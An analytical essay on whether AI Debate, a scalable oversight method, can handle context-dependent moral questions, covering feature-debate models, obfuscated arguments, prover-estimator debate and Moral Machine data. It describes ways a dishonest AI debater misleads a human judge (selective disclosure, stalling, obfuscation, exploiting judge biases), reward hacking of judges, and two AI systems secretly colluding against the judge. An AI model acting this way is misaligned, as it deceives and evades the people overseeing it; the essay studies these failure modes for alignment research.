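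Suppose the promise loses its force if at least six of the ten incidents occurred, and keeps it otherwise. Any one incident on its own makes no difference, so adding up their separate effects gives zero, yet the ten together cancel the promise. If considerations did combine by addition and Alice gave the wrong total, at least one figure in the sum would have to be wrong, and Bob could point to it. Here the error lies in how Alice combines the incidents, so Bob will not find it by checking them one at a time.

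Bob can respond by making the pattern itself the disputed point, claiming that these ten incidents together would frighten a reasonable person. Alice may deny that one of them happened, or add a fact that makes them look harmless, such as that the tenant asked for the calls. But she can no longer refute the claim by showing that one incident is innocent, because the manager reads a paragraph describing all ten and judges them as a whole.

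Irving and colleagues offer a related remedy for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. Each debater must state how confident it is in each point, and an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated its confidence in it. This helps when the facts are uncertain, but it helps less with the agent's behaviour, where everyone may agree on the facts and still disagree about their overall significance.

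So Debate can handle features that matter only in combination, if a description of them fits into a statement the judge can take in. Ten incidents would easily fit into one statement. If the relevant pattern ran through six thousand messages, Bob would have to summarise them, Alice would challenge the summary, and the manager would have to judge parts of it without seeing the whole. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. They note that such a judge can still be adequate in theory, as when an amateur checks a game of Go for illegal moves and then counts the score, but they suspect it would be harder for people judging real arguments.

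### What the debaters choose to mention

A debater can mislead without saying anything false. Irving and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole image, and a third, the judge, saw only the six pixels they revealed between them. Neither program could falsify a pixel, but one argued for the wrong digit and chose pixels to support it. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from six pixels picked at random. The honest program won 88.9% of the debates, so pixels chosen by two opponents were much more informative than random ones.

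The lies that succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suggest that this happened because the programs could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. An honest program could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

Moral cases also depend on things that are absent. The tenant's promise lacks force partly because the lease contains no penalty. Bob cannot quote a clause that doesn't exist, but he can challenge Alice to quote it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which people debate whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel, Bob can win by revealing it, so if he leaves it hidden, he in effect admits that she is telling the truth. A claim that something is absent can work the same way, as long as the opponent has access to the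 same file.

True statements that change how the judge sees the case are harder to deal with. Alice might mention that the tenant thanked the agent afterwards, that the waiting renter has a small child and that the tenant paid late twice in the spring. Each of these could reasonably influence the manager. The late payments might also make her take the threat less seriously, which would be a mistake if the threat cancels the promise regardless of the tenant's record.

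Irving and colleagues would instruct judges to penalise a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it. Bob could point out that a tenant who pays late can still be the victim of a threat, and the manager might well agree. But to follow that instruction, judges must be able to tell misleading emphasis from useful context. Atomists can do this in principle, because a fact outside the whole reason should not affect that reason. For a holist, any fact might properly change the force of another, so deciding whether Alice's remark misleads or adds useful context requires the same kind of moral judgement as the original question.

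### Judges who do not see the point

If McDowell is right that moral knowledge is a way of seeing situations, Bob's remark about the threat will settle the debate only for a manager who can see why a threat matters. A manager who believes people must always keep their word will side with Alice, and repeating the remark won't help Bob.

Irving, by contrast, says in the Future of Life Institute interview that "there's not going to be magic in decision making". He expects a very smart person with a better way to reach a decision to be able to explain it to him, although he allows that people may rationalise and give reasons other than the ones that moved them. McDowell can accept that wise people are able to explain themselves by pointing to the feature that matters, comparing the case with others and describing it in a more revealing way. But on his view the explanation works only for a listener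 who already has some of the same sensitivity.

Defenders of Debate can accept much of this. It is usually easier to recognise that a consideration matters than to think of it oneself. Irving and Askell rely on this when they say that a strong enough judge could check reasoning she could not have produced herself. A manager who would never have wondered how the promise came about may still change her mind when she hears about the threat. So the judge needs less moral perceptiveness than someone who decides the case alone, but she still needs some.

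People also cannot readily turn some judgements into arguments. Irving mentions a forecaster who has looked at a lot of past weather and just feels that it will rain tomorrow. It is not obvious how a debate could use that feeling, because the feeling contains no step for the opponent to attack or the judge to check. Irving considers this problem unsolved but is fairly optimistic about it. The same problem arises with the experienced letting agent who senses from a tenant's messages that something is wrong.

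Training could make a gap in the judges' sensitivity worse. If judges hardly ever respond when a debater mentions humiliation, a system that raises it wastes a turn, so both systems learn to talk about something else. Later judges, including some who would have cared, then never hear about it. Irving and Askell describe this risk more generally when they call Debate an amplifier. Judges who correct their biases once somebody exposes them encourage less biased debates, but judges who welcome statements that confirm their biases encourage debaters to exploit them. This suggests that Debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but Irving and Askell call the idea only an intuition and say that the threshold might differ widely between questions.

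### Doubts about human judges

Irving and colleagues, who invented Debate, raised some of the earliest doubts about using it for moral questions. They observe that someone could easily trust Debate to tell cats from dogs and still be sceptical about complex moral questions, because it is unclear whether people will give up moral sentiments that are wrong. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Their theorem about the power of idealised debates does not address this, because it assumes a judge who makes no errors.

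More recent evidence on factual questions is moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after they read a debate between two AI systems. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong. So people can give up mistaken beliefs in response to a debate, although many still ended up with the wrong answer. Moral sentiments may be harder to shift than factual beliefs.

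Using several judges works well against random error. If three judges each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right 78% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting among several people produced the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges share. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce such systematic errors, and Irving (2025) accepts in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a safety argument for Debate has to allow for judges who are systematically wrong as well as inconsistent. If McDowell is right, a shared lack of moral sensitivity would be one source of such errors.

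Voting also brings back the problem of dividing a judgement into parts. Suppose three judges consider two steps of Bob's argument and its conclusion:

| | The threat made her promise | Such a threat cancels a promise | Her promise has no force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each step and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Irving raises this difficulty in the Future of Life Institute interview when he asks whether people should vote on each debate or reflect individually first and vote afterwards. He thinks some mixture of the two is probably necessary but does not know what it would look like.

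These doubts are hard to test on moral questions. Experiments on Debate usually need debaters who know something the judge doesn't, and a correct answer to compare with the verdict. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which studied debates on subjective questions with an AI model as judge, calls it "highly challenging" to create such a difference in expertise for moral reasoning. An experimenter can hide the tenant's file from the judge, but it is far less clear how to give the debaters better moral judgement than the judge has.

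Irving suggests two partial solutions. One is to test a feature of the answer that almost everyone accepts, for example that the name on a résumé should make no difference. The other is to find two experts who agree on a moral question and require one to argue for the opposite view. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with Debate made AI systems less likely to exploit flaws in how a judge scores them, but cautions that tasks involving value judgements "may behave differently". It also predicts that systems will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

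### Debate as a way of reflecting

*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* makes a more positive case for debate. It draws on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the method of revising principles and judgements about cases in light of each other. Someone who does this alone has to think of the objections herself. Two AI systems competing to win a debate could draw on far more knowledge and raise better objections.

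The tenant debate could work like this. The manager starts by believing that tenants should keep their promises. Bob tells her about the threat, and she decides that a promise binds only if nobody obtained it by deception. Alice then describes a tenant who repeated her promise after learning the truth, and the manager revises her principle again. A particularist would expect these revisions to continue indefinitely, but could still think that each one improved the manager's view of the case in front of her.

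Reflection also involves comparing one's verdicts across many cases, but Irving and colleagues treat each debate as a separate game. The rules don't make the manager's verdict on this tenant consistent with her verdict on another tenant last month. Bob would probably raise the earlier case if it helped him. But if consistency with past cases favoured neither side, neither debater would have a reason to mention them.

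The post acknowledges that different people will probably reach different equilibria, which leaves little hope of training one AI system on values that everybody shares. It also reports Richard Ngo's concern that debates may eventually become too difficult for people to judge, even when the debaters break their claims down into small facts. Finally, it mentions the danger that two AI systems that don't share human values might secretly cooperate against the judge.

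Irving has reservations about reflective equilibrium as the target, as well as about the method. In the Future of Life Institute interview he says he would not trust it "applied incautiously", and would reject its verdict if that verdict were to lock in people's present values permanently. He would prefer debaters to be able to win by showing that a question is too uncertain or too dangerous to settle yet. Irving and colleagues build this option into the game. Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska seems to offset.

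Admitting ignorance is useful only if the decision can wait. Irving and Askell think it usually can when the stakes for humanity are high, but not when a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right. The property manager's case is in between. She can spend another day on the file, but if she is still undecided on Friday, the tenant stays and the other renter has to find somewhere else to sleep.

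## What mathematical models of debate show about context-dependent questions

Mathematical models of debate make it possible to prove how much of a case a judge must see before a debate reliably reaches the right answer, and how that amount depends on the way the parts of the case interact. Such proofs cannot establish whether a property manager will see why a false threat matters.

### Debates that only reveal facts

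Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a stripped-down version of Debate that they call feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a question asks for the value of some function f of those features. For a yes/no question, f is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The debate goes as follows:

1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each gives an answer between 0 and 1.
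2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed N features.
3. The judge, who has now seen 2N features, considers every world that fits them. Her estimate is the average value of f across those worlds, weighted by how likely each one is.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to her estimate wins.

The debaters never lie in this model, because an opponent would point out a lie and the judge could check the feature in question.

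If the answer depends on at most N features, a debate of N rounds leads to the right answer, because either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features. This holds however the features interact. If only the tenant's promise, the threat and a later repetition of the promise matter, three rounds are enough, as long as the manager judges correctly once she knows about all three. A particularist could accept this, since judging a complete case correctly does not require a rule. But the model assumes a judge who already knows the right verdict for every complete world, and on moral questions, whether a judge has that competence is part of the dispute.

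A debate can fail when the answer depends on even one more feature than the honest debater can reveal. Suppose a promise is binding only if four conditions hold, all four do hold, and each debater can reveal three features. The honest debater reveals that three of the conditions hold, while the dishonest debater reveals only irrelevant features, such as the colour of the front door. If the judge thinks the fourth condition has only a 1% chance of holding, her final estimate that the promise is binding is also 1%, even though it is binding. The dishonest debater can cause this error without making an argument, by not revealing the fourth condition.

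A dishonest debater can also stall. He might reveal that the tenant signed a second agreement, which looks bad for her until the honest debater reveals that it concerns a parking space. The two facts cancel out, but the honest debater has lost a turn. With enough facts like this, the dishonest debater can keep stalling until the judge runs out of patience.

### Whether an odd number of features hold

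The hardest questions for feature debate include those whose answer flips whenever any single feature changes. Suppose there are four yes/no features, each as likely to hold as not, and the question is whether an odd number of them hold. The judge learns that the first three hold. The answer is then yes if the fourth doesn't hold and no if it does. These are equally likely, so her estimate is still 1/2, as it was before the debate.

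A question about the average is much easier. If she wants to know what proportion of the four features hold, then after seeing three that do, her estimate is (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875, and the true figure can only be 0.75 or 1. The table shows both estimates in a world where all four features hold:

| Features revealed | Proportion that hold | Chance that an odd number hold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
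| 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

In a three-round debate the judge sees six features, more than the four she needs. But either debater can keep the judge's estimate at 1/2 by using all three turns to reveal irrelevant features, because the other debater can then reveal only three of those four. The best answer for both debaters is therefore 1/2, which is wrong in every possible world.

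Dancy's drug example is a small question of this kind. If everything is either red or blue, the thing in front of someone is red when either it looks red to her or she has taken the drug, but not both. If half of all people had taken the drug, a red appearance would be no evidence either way. It is good evidence in real life only because hardly anyone has taken such a drug. So a default reason, at least for belief, may reflect which cases are common, even when the underlying rule is as interactive as possible.

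Kovařík and Carey also consider features that rarely hold. If each of the four features has a 10% chance of holding and all of them do, the judge's probability that an odd number hold goes from 30% to 76%, 18%, 90% and finally 0% as she learns about each one. She is fairly confident at almost every step, but each new fact reverses her view, so if the debate stops early, whoever spoke last probably wins. Something similar could happen to the manager as she hears about the promise, the threat, the repeated promise and perhaps a second threat.

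This suggests testing a debate by repeating it with the speaking order reversed. If the judge's final estimate can range from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the order, then even perfect debaters may give an answer at least 0.3 away from the truth. A large difference is therefore a warning sign. Finding no difference is less reassuring, because the version with four equally likely features and three rounds fails even though the order makes no difference.

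### Independent evidence and limited influence

Debate does much better when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. Suppose the question is whether the letting agent knew that the penalty didn't exist, and the judge starts with even odds. The strength of a piece of evidence is the number of times it doubles the odds in favour of its side. The evidence that the agent knew has strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and the evidence against has strengths of 2 and 1. If each debater can reveal two facts, both choose their strongest. The total is 5 − 3 = 2 doublings, so the odds that the agent knew are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. With all the evidence, the total would be 3 doublings, or about 89%.

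The error comes only from the difference between what the two debaters left out. The judge can also stop early. For example, if the losing debater's last fact had a strength of 1 and he has two turns left, he can add at most two doublings.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. It requires that once the judge knows whether the agent knew, she can learn nothing more about one fact from another. Dancy's drug example violates this, because taking the drug changes what a red appearance is evidence for. Kovařík and Carey think independence is often a reasonable approximation when someone weighs pros and cons, for example in choosing a car. For a holist, it would be a much worse approximation when weighing the pros and cons of holding the tenant to her promise.

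A second favourable result allows some interaction. Here each argument reveals only part of a feature, as when someone learns which city a person lives in but not the address. Kovařík and Carey assume a ceiling on how much each feature can affect the answer. The first can account for at most half of the possible variation, the second for at most a quarter, the third for an eighth, and so on. If L is the largest possible difference between the answers in any two worlds, the error after N rounds is at most

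L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. When answers run from 0 to 1, sixteen rounds bring the error down to 1/16 at most, and a hundred rounds to less than 1/1,000.

A feature in this model may raise the answer in one world and lower it in another, as long as its effect stays under its ceiling. The model therefore allows reasons to change direction, but it does not allow a feature that normally counts for almost nothing to be decisive in an unusual case, as when red shoelaces are a signal to an accomplice. Debaters who used their rounds on the features with the highest ceilings would overlook the shoelaces.

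### Narrowing the dispute by halves

Real debaters can make high-level claims as well as reveal facts. Kovařík and Carey expect these claims, which debaters then have to stand by, to be critical to the success of debate. In the odd-number question, for example, suppose that features 1, 2 and 4 hold and feature 3 does not, so the right answer is yes. Alice claims that the number of features that hold is even.

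* Alice first has to say whether the number is odd or even in each half of the list. To be consistent, Alice says that both halves are even. Bob disputes the second half.
* Alice then has to say whether feature 3 holds and whether feature 4 holds. To keep the second half even, Alice says that both do. Bob disputes feature 3.

The judge looks at feature 3, sees that it does not hold, and declares Bob the winner. She has looked at only one of the four features, and the only other thing she had to know was that two even numbers add up to an even number. The method takes ten steps for 1,024 features and about twenty for a million.

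Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting the prime numbers below a huge number x. Alice states how many there are below x and how many below x/2. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which one. They continue until they disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. The method also works for a long sequence of steps, such as a simulation of a physical process. Alice states the result at the halfway point, and the debaters narrow their disagreement to one step.

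### How far idealised debates can reach

These examples are instances of a general theorem that Irving and colleagues prove about a class of problems called PSPACE. A computer can solve a problem in this class using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube, although it may need an extremely long time. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go that limits the number of turns.

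For any problem in PSPACE, a fast and simple judge can be designed so that debate between perfect players gives the right answer, in a number of turns that grows only modestly with the length of the question. A judge alone can answer only the questions she can work out herself. With one helper, she can also answer questions for which the helper can show her a proof she can check. Adding an opponent who can object to the proof lets her answer more questions, and so does each additional round.

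There is no limit on how much the parts of a PSPACE problem can interact. In Go, for example, a stone can help or hurt the player who placed it, depending on the rest of the board. So holism alone doesn't make a question impossible to resolve by debate. But the theorem lets a mathematician choose a judge to suit the problem, while a debate judged by the property manager has to rely on the moral judgement she already has. Irving and colleagues describe such results only as analogies and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

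Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They count the yes/no entries that she must look up, either in the case itself or in the transcript. Their main technique is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out the whole calculation that leads from the features to the answer, as a series of simple logical steps. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means, and then checks the result of that step against its two inputs. If the calculation has s steps, she needs at most

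log₂(s) + 3

look-ups. A calculation with a billion steps requires no more than 33.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions efficient debate can settle are essentially those a judge can settle with a number of look-ups that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of features. They give a figure of about 20 look-ups for a million features. In one of their examples, the odd-number question, the judge can't manage with many fewer look-ups, even if she chooses them at random.

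The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a rule that both debaters and the judge know in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have realistic limits, or when the process depends on asking people about their values.

### Whether moral sub-claims have their own answers

Halving works for the odd-number question because each intermediate claim can be judged separately. Whether an odd number of features 3 and 4 hold doesn't depend on features 1 and 2, although the final answer depends on all four. So a question can be easy to divide even when all its parts interact, if the debaters can find intermediate claims like these.

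Now suppose the tenant's promise and the waiting renter are in one half of the case, and the threat and everything after it are in the other. Alice has to say what the first half supports. With the earlier numbers, the promise is worth +3 or −1, depending on a fact in the second half. Bob can't show that Alice's figure for the first half is wrong, because the first half has no right figure on its own.

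Alice could instead say what the first half supports for each possible state of the second. The length of this statement depends on the rule. For the odd-number question it is very short, since only whether the second half's number is odd or even matters. But suppose the answer depends on ten yes/no features through an arbitrary rule, and Alice divides them into two groups of five. The second group has 32 possible states, and the first group might support something different in each.

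Another option is to write the context into the claim, as in "If a tenant promised because of a false threat and has not repeated the promise since, the promise has no force." This claim can be judged on its own if it mentions everything that could change the answer. Defenders of short moral principles would expect a few clauses to be enough. Holton would add "and that's it", which makes it a claim about the whole case again.

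The method for long sequences might work even if, as Lechler interprets Dancy, people revise their judgements as they work through a case. Alice could describe what the manager would think after reading half the file, and Bob could dispute this. Eventually they would disagree only about how one more email would change a particular view of the case. The manager could judge that without reading the rest of the file.

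This works only if a short note can record everything about her view that affects how she would react to the next email. If she senses that the tenant was frightened but can't put that sense into words, the note will leave it out. Irving and colleagues also say that the method works only for processes in which each step fully determines the next, and human reflection may not be like that.

### When no short rule exists

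An additive rule for ten yes/no features needs 10 weights. If each pair of features can also interact, it needs another 45. A rule that allows any interaction may need a weight for each of the 1,023 non-empty combinations of features. Estimating that many weights would take a very large number of cases.

But the number of interactions says little about how long the rule is. For four features with values of 0 or 1, the odd-number rule is

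odd = (sum of the features) − 2(sum of the products of pairs) + 4(sum of the products of triples) − 8(product of all four)

This formula gives a non-zero weight to all fifteen combinations. If all four features hold, it gives 4 − 12 + 16 − 8 = 0, as it should. In words, the same rule is "say yes if an odd number of features hold".

Any rule for ten yes/no features is also finite, since someone could list the verdicts for all 1,024 possible cases. If no finite combining rule exists, as Berker takes particularists to claim, that must be because the supply of possible reasons, or of degrees of strength, is unlimited. The result about look-ups still applies in some of these cases, because it allows a different rule for each number of features, so no single finite rule has to cover cases of every size. It only requires that the rules don't grow too fast as the number of features increases.

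The saving disappears when the rule for a given size is no shorter than the complete list of cases. For ten features, a calculation of about a thousand steps gives a limit of 10 + 3 = 13 look-ups, so the judge would do better to read the ten features herself.

In that situation, Alice and Bob can still use debate to settle facts one by one, such as whether the tenant promised, whether the agent threatened her and whether the lease contains a penalty, but the manager then has to judge the agreed facts as a whole. If there are only a few facts, the first result about feature debate applies, and the manager needs no rule. If there are thousands that all bear on one another, the debaters cannot give her a smaller question to judge.

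### Flaws that nobody can find

Even when every sub-claim has a definite answer, the debaters may not know which one is false. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example from number theory. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, so both debaters know that it has factors, but nobody has a fast way to find them. Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime, dividing the numbers below x into ranges and saying that no range contains a factor.

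Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. He picks a range of them, and Alice divides it into smaller ranges. With ten ranges at each of three levels, choosing at random would lead him to the false claim in only one debate in a thousand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this kind of obfuscation also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

It could happen in the tenant case too. Suppose Alice divides six thousand messages into sixty batches and claims that no batch contains anything that pressured the tenant. Bob is sure from the way the tenant gave notice that somebody pressured her, but he can't find a message that did. If one batch contains a threat, one of Alice's claims is false and the problem is obfuscation. If the pressure came from small remarks in every batch, each claim might be true and the conclusion that nobody pressured the tenant still false. Both cases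 would look much the same to the manager, because Bob would insist that the argument is wrong without being able to say where.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a new protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and how likely they are to be true or false together.
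3. Alice chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. Alice divides that sub-claim further and Bob gives new probabilities. Alice gains if these show that the old one was wrong in the direction Alice said, and loses if they show the opposite.
5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

Suppose Alice makes a hundred sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can defeat the argument without finding the flaw by giving each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true and adding that exactly one is false. If Alice picks one and says that Bob's figure is too low, Alice is probably right, but only by one percentage point, so the reward is tiny.

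The same reply also works against an honest argument. If all hundred sub-claims are true, Bob can still give each a 99% probability of being true and say that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each sub-claim, so an honest Alice has little to gain by correcting him.

For this reason, the guarantee for an honest prover covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, however the errors are correlated. In the example with a hundred true sub-claims, ε is 1% and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 100. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 version corrects.

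Working out ρ for a few simple arguments shows what the condition excludes:

| How the parts settle the answer | Errors that would change it | ρ |
|---|---|---:|
| Whether an odd number of 12 features hold | Any one of the 12 | 12 |
| All 12 conditions must hold, and they do | Any one of the 12 | 12 |
| More than half of 12 must hold, and 7 do | Any one of the 7 | 7 |
| More than half of 12 must hold, and 8 do | Any two of the 8 | 4 |
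| At least 6 of 10 incidents amount to intimidation, and all 10 occurred | Any five of the 10 | 2 |

The odd-number question has the highest possible value for twelve parts, so the condition excludes one extreme kind of interaction. But the last row is also holistic, since no single incident matters on its own, and it is the most stable of the five. The two majority questions are ordinary tallies that give every feature the same weight, and the closer one is much less stable. Stability depends on how many errors it would take to change the conclusion, and a holistic question can be stable or unstable.

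The second row could cause trouble for a familiar kind of moral principle. Suppose a promise is binding unless one of eleven disablers is present. To show that a tenant's promise is binding, Alice has to establish twelve conditions: that the tenant made it and that each of the eleven disablers is absent. To show that it is not binding because of a threat, she only has to establish the threat, and ρ is 1. So the protocol would struggle with binding promises but easily handle non-binding ones, even though both cases follow from the same short rule.

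Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability only so that honest provers can win. Without it, an honest estimator can still, on average, beat a prover who argues for false answers. The protocol therefore rejects delicate arguments whether they are true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find this natural for imprecise human judgements, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on the exact way many such judgements fit together. That seems right for a chain of a hundred doubtful steps, but less obviously right for a promise with nothing wrong with it.

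Repeatedly halving an unstable question does not avoid the condition. Each step of the odd-number debate has only two parts, so ρ is 2. But each additional level of the debate halves the reward that an honest prover can count on, and a million features require about twenty levels, so developers might have to run about a million (2²⁰) debates before training gave them a useful signal. Larger groups of sub-claims also create a lot of work for Bob, because he has to give a probability to every combination of true and false answers, and ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations.

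The guarantee for honest provers also requires Alice to know the correct answer to every sub-claim that could come up. This requirement bears on holism more directly than stability does. If the question of what the promise counts for has no answer apart from the rest of the case, Alice can't know the answer, however capable she is.

Irving explains in an online comment why the requirement matters. Mathematicians can always recast a problem in an algebraic form that provides much independent evidence, which they can turn into stability. But the prover has to know the answers to the new claims, and it may be that nobody does. Brown's way of rescuing additivity has a similar problem, because it depends on knowing the value of someone's being either happy or not virtuous.

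## Experiments with people: judging whole cases or rating their parts

Researchers can estimate how often interactions between moral considerations change people's verdicts by fitting formulas to large numbers of moral choices and checking how much the fit improves when the formulas let features affect one another. This is a separate question from whether moral considerations interact in principle. Other experiments compare overall judgements with separate ratings of the parts, but nearly all of them concern hiring, grading or prediction.

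### Adding up lives in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. It collected about forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. The possible victims come in twenty types, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the roughly fifteen million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

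Their starting model is additive. Each type of victim has a fixed value, and a group's value v is the sum of its members' values, minus a penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally. The chance that a participant saves the group on the left is

P(left) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

The chance of saving each group depends only on the difference between the two groups' values. If the values are equal, each group has a 50% chance of being saved. The more valuable group has a 73% chance if the values differ by 1 and an 88% chance if they differ by 2.

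For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network on the same information without telling it that values add up. The network had over three thousand adjustable numbers and the additive model had 22. On dilemmas that the models had not seen before, they predicted individual choices as follows:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---:|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
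| Victims' values only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties added together | 75.6% |
| The same sum, plus interactions chosen by the researchers | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Approximate upper limit | 80.4% |

No model could reach 100%, because people disagree. If 70% of participants swerve in some dilemma, the best single prediction is wrong about the other 30%. The upper limit comes from looking up what most participants chose in each dilemma, and it is probably a little too high, since it is tested on the same choices it was calculated from. Guessing would be right half the time, and the upper limit is 30.4 points above that. The sum achieves 25.6 of those points, or about 84%, and the interactions add another 1.2 points, or about 4%.

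A more conventional analysis found even less. It started with every two-way and three-way interaction among the original features and dropped those that made no reliable difference. Accuracy stayed between 75.7% and 75.9%, at most 0.3 points better than the plain sum. The interactions that mattered were distinctions between whole groups of victims, such as "humans against animals". Agrawal and colleagues estimate that building that distinction out of the original features would take at least a twenty-way interaction, although it can be stated in three words. As with the question of whether an odd number of features hold, the number of interacting features is a poor guide to the length of the rule.

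The final rule is long, however, with about 210 weights. The researchers found the extra features by looking at the dilemmas where the sum and the network disagreed most.

### Where the sum reversed the verdict

A small average gain can hide large errors in particular cases. In the dilemma where the additive model and the network disagreed most, the car would kill a person crossing illegally unless it swerved and hit an animal crossing legally. About 30% of the 2,541 participants let it kill the person, but the additive model predicted 70%. It had learned one penalty for swerving and another for crossing illegally, and together these outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. Participants evidently gave both considerations much less weight when the alternative was to kill an animal.

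Agrawal and colleagues fixed this by adding a rule that favours humans over animals. The model then overestimated how willing participants were to save criminals, so the rule needed an exception. A generalist could describe this as ordinary progress towards a complete principle, while a particularist would expect the exceptions to continue.

Single surprising verdicts in the raw data deserve some suspicion. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% did. The researchers concluded that the odd result was noise, which is why they looked for disagreements with the network instead of with the data.

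They also tested three of their findings on about two thousand new participants, after publishing their predictions. In the first test, between 63% and 78% of participants saved a criminal over a dog, depending on the circumstances, while between 79% and 91% saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. This confirms that people treat criminals differently, but an additive model could produce the same result by giving criminals a low value. The earlier model is better evidence of an interaction, because it already had a separate value for criminals and still needed the exception.

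The second finding comes closer to a direct test of addition. Participants choose between a child and an elderly person, and then between the same two with an adult added to each side. If values add, the two adults cancel out. In the Moral Machine data, they did when the child was crossing legally, since 88% saved a boy with or without a man beside him. But when the boy was crossing illegally in the path of the car, 64% saved him if he was alone and only 52% if he was with a man. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the rules but are less forgiving when an adult who ought to know better is with them. If so, crossing illegally counts against a group only to the extent that its members are responsible for it, much as a promise counts only if the tenant made it freely.

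Three of the four predicted differences in the new experiment were statistically significant, but in the published figures they are in the opposite direction to the prediction, for example 71% with the adult and 64% without. Someone may have swapped the column labels. If not, the experiment contradicts the original finding.

The third finding shows how much an apparent interaction can depend on the scale. When there was no crossing signal, participants saved a woman in the car's path 55% of the time, close to the 50% average of the rates for legal and illegal crossing. They saved a man only 14% of the time, when the average was 25%. Agrawal and colleagues say that participants did not give men the benefit of the doubt. But in the additive model, equal steps in value do not produce equal steps in percentages. Suppose that 40% would save the man if he were crossing legally and 10% if he were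 crossing illegally. The average is 25%, but a value halfway between the two corresponds to about 21%. So some of the shortfall may occur without any interaction.

These results usefully supplement Kagan's argument about interactions, because nobody picked the dilemmas as counterexamples to a moral theory. But they cover a narrow part of ethics in which addition has an obvious advantage. Saving a life nearly always counts in favour of an action, and no participant had to decide whether a threat cancels a promise. The models also predict what people choose, whether or not they choose well. In the final model, a large man has a value of 0.17 and an ordinary man 0.34, so an AI adviser that learned to match these choices perfectly would give less weight to saving fat people.

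Consistency has the same limitation. UC Santa Barbara reports that researchers there and at the Universidad del Desarrollo in Chile found evidence that people have a nonconscious mental system for trading off competing moral values. People often partially satisfied two duties instead of choosing between them, and their judgements met a demanding economic standard of consistency. Roughly, someone meets that standard if all their choices could come from maximising a single quantity. The quantity need not be a sum, and someone could consistently maximise the wrong thing.

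### Why a sum can predict well even if holism is true

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which nothing contributes separately. Participants estimated the values of ellipses that differed in size (i), eccentricity (j) and greyness (k). The experimenters had assigned the values by the formula

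value = ij + jk + ik

Every term is a product of two dimensions, so how much an ellipse's size adds to its value depends entirely on its shape and colour. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three dimensions correlated at 0.97 with the true values.

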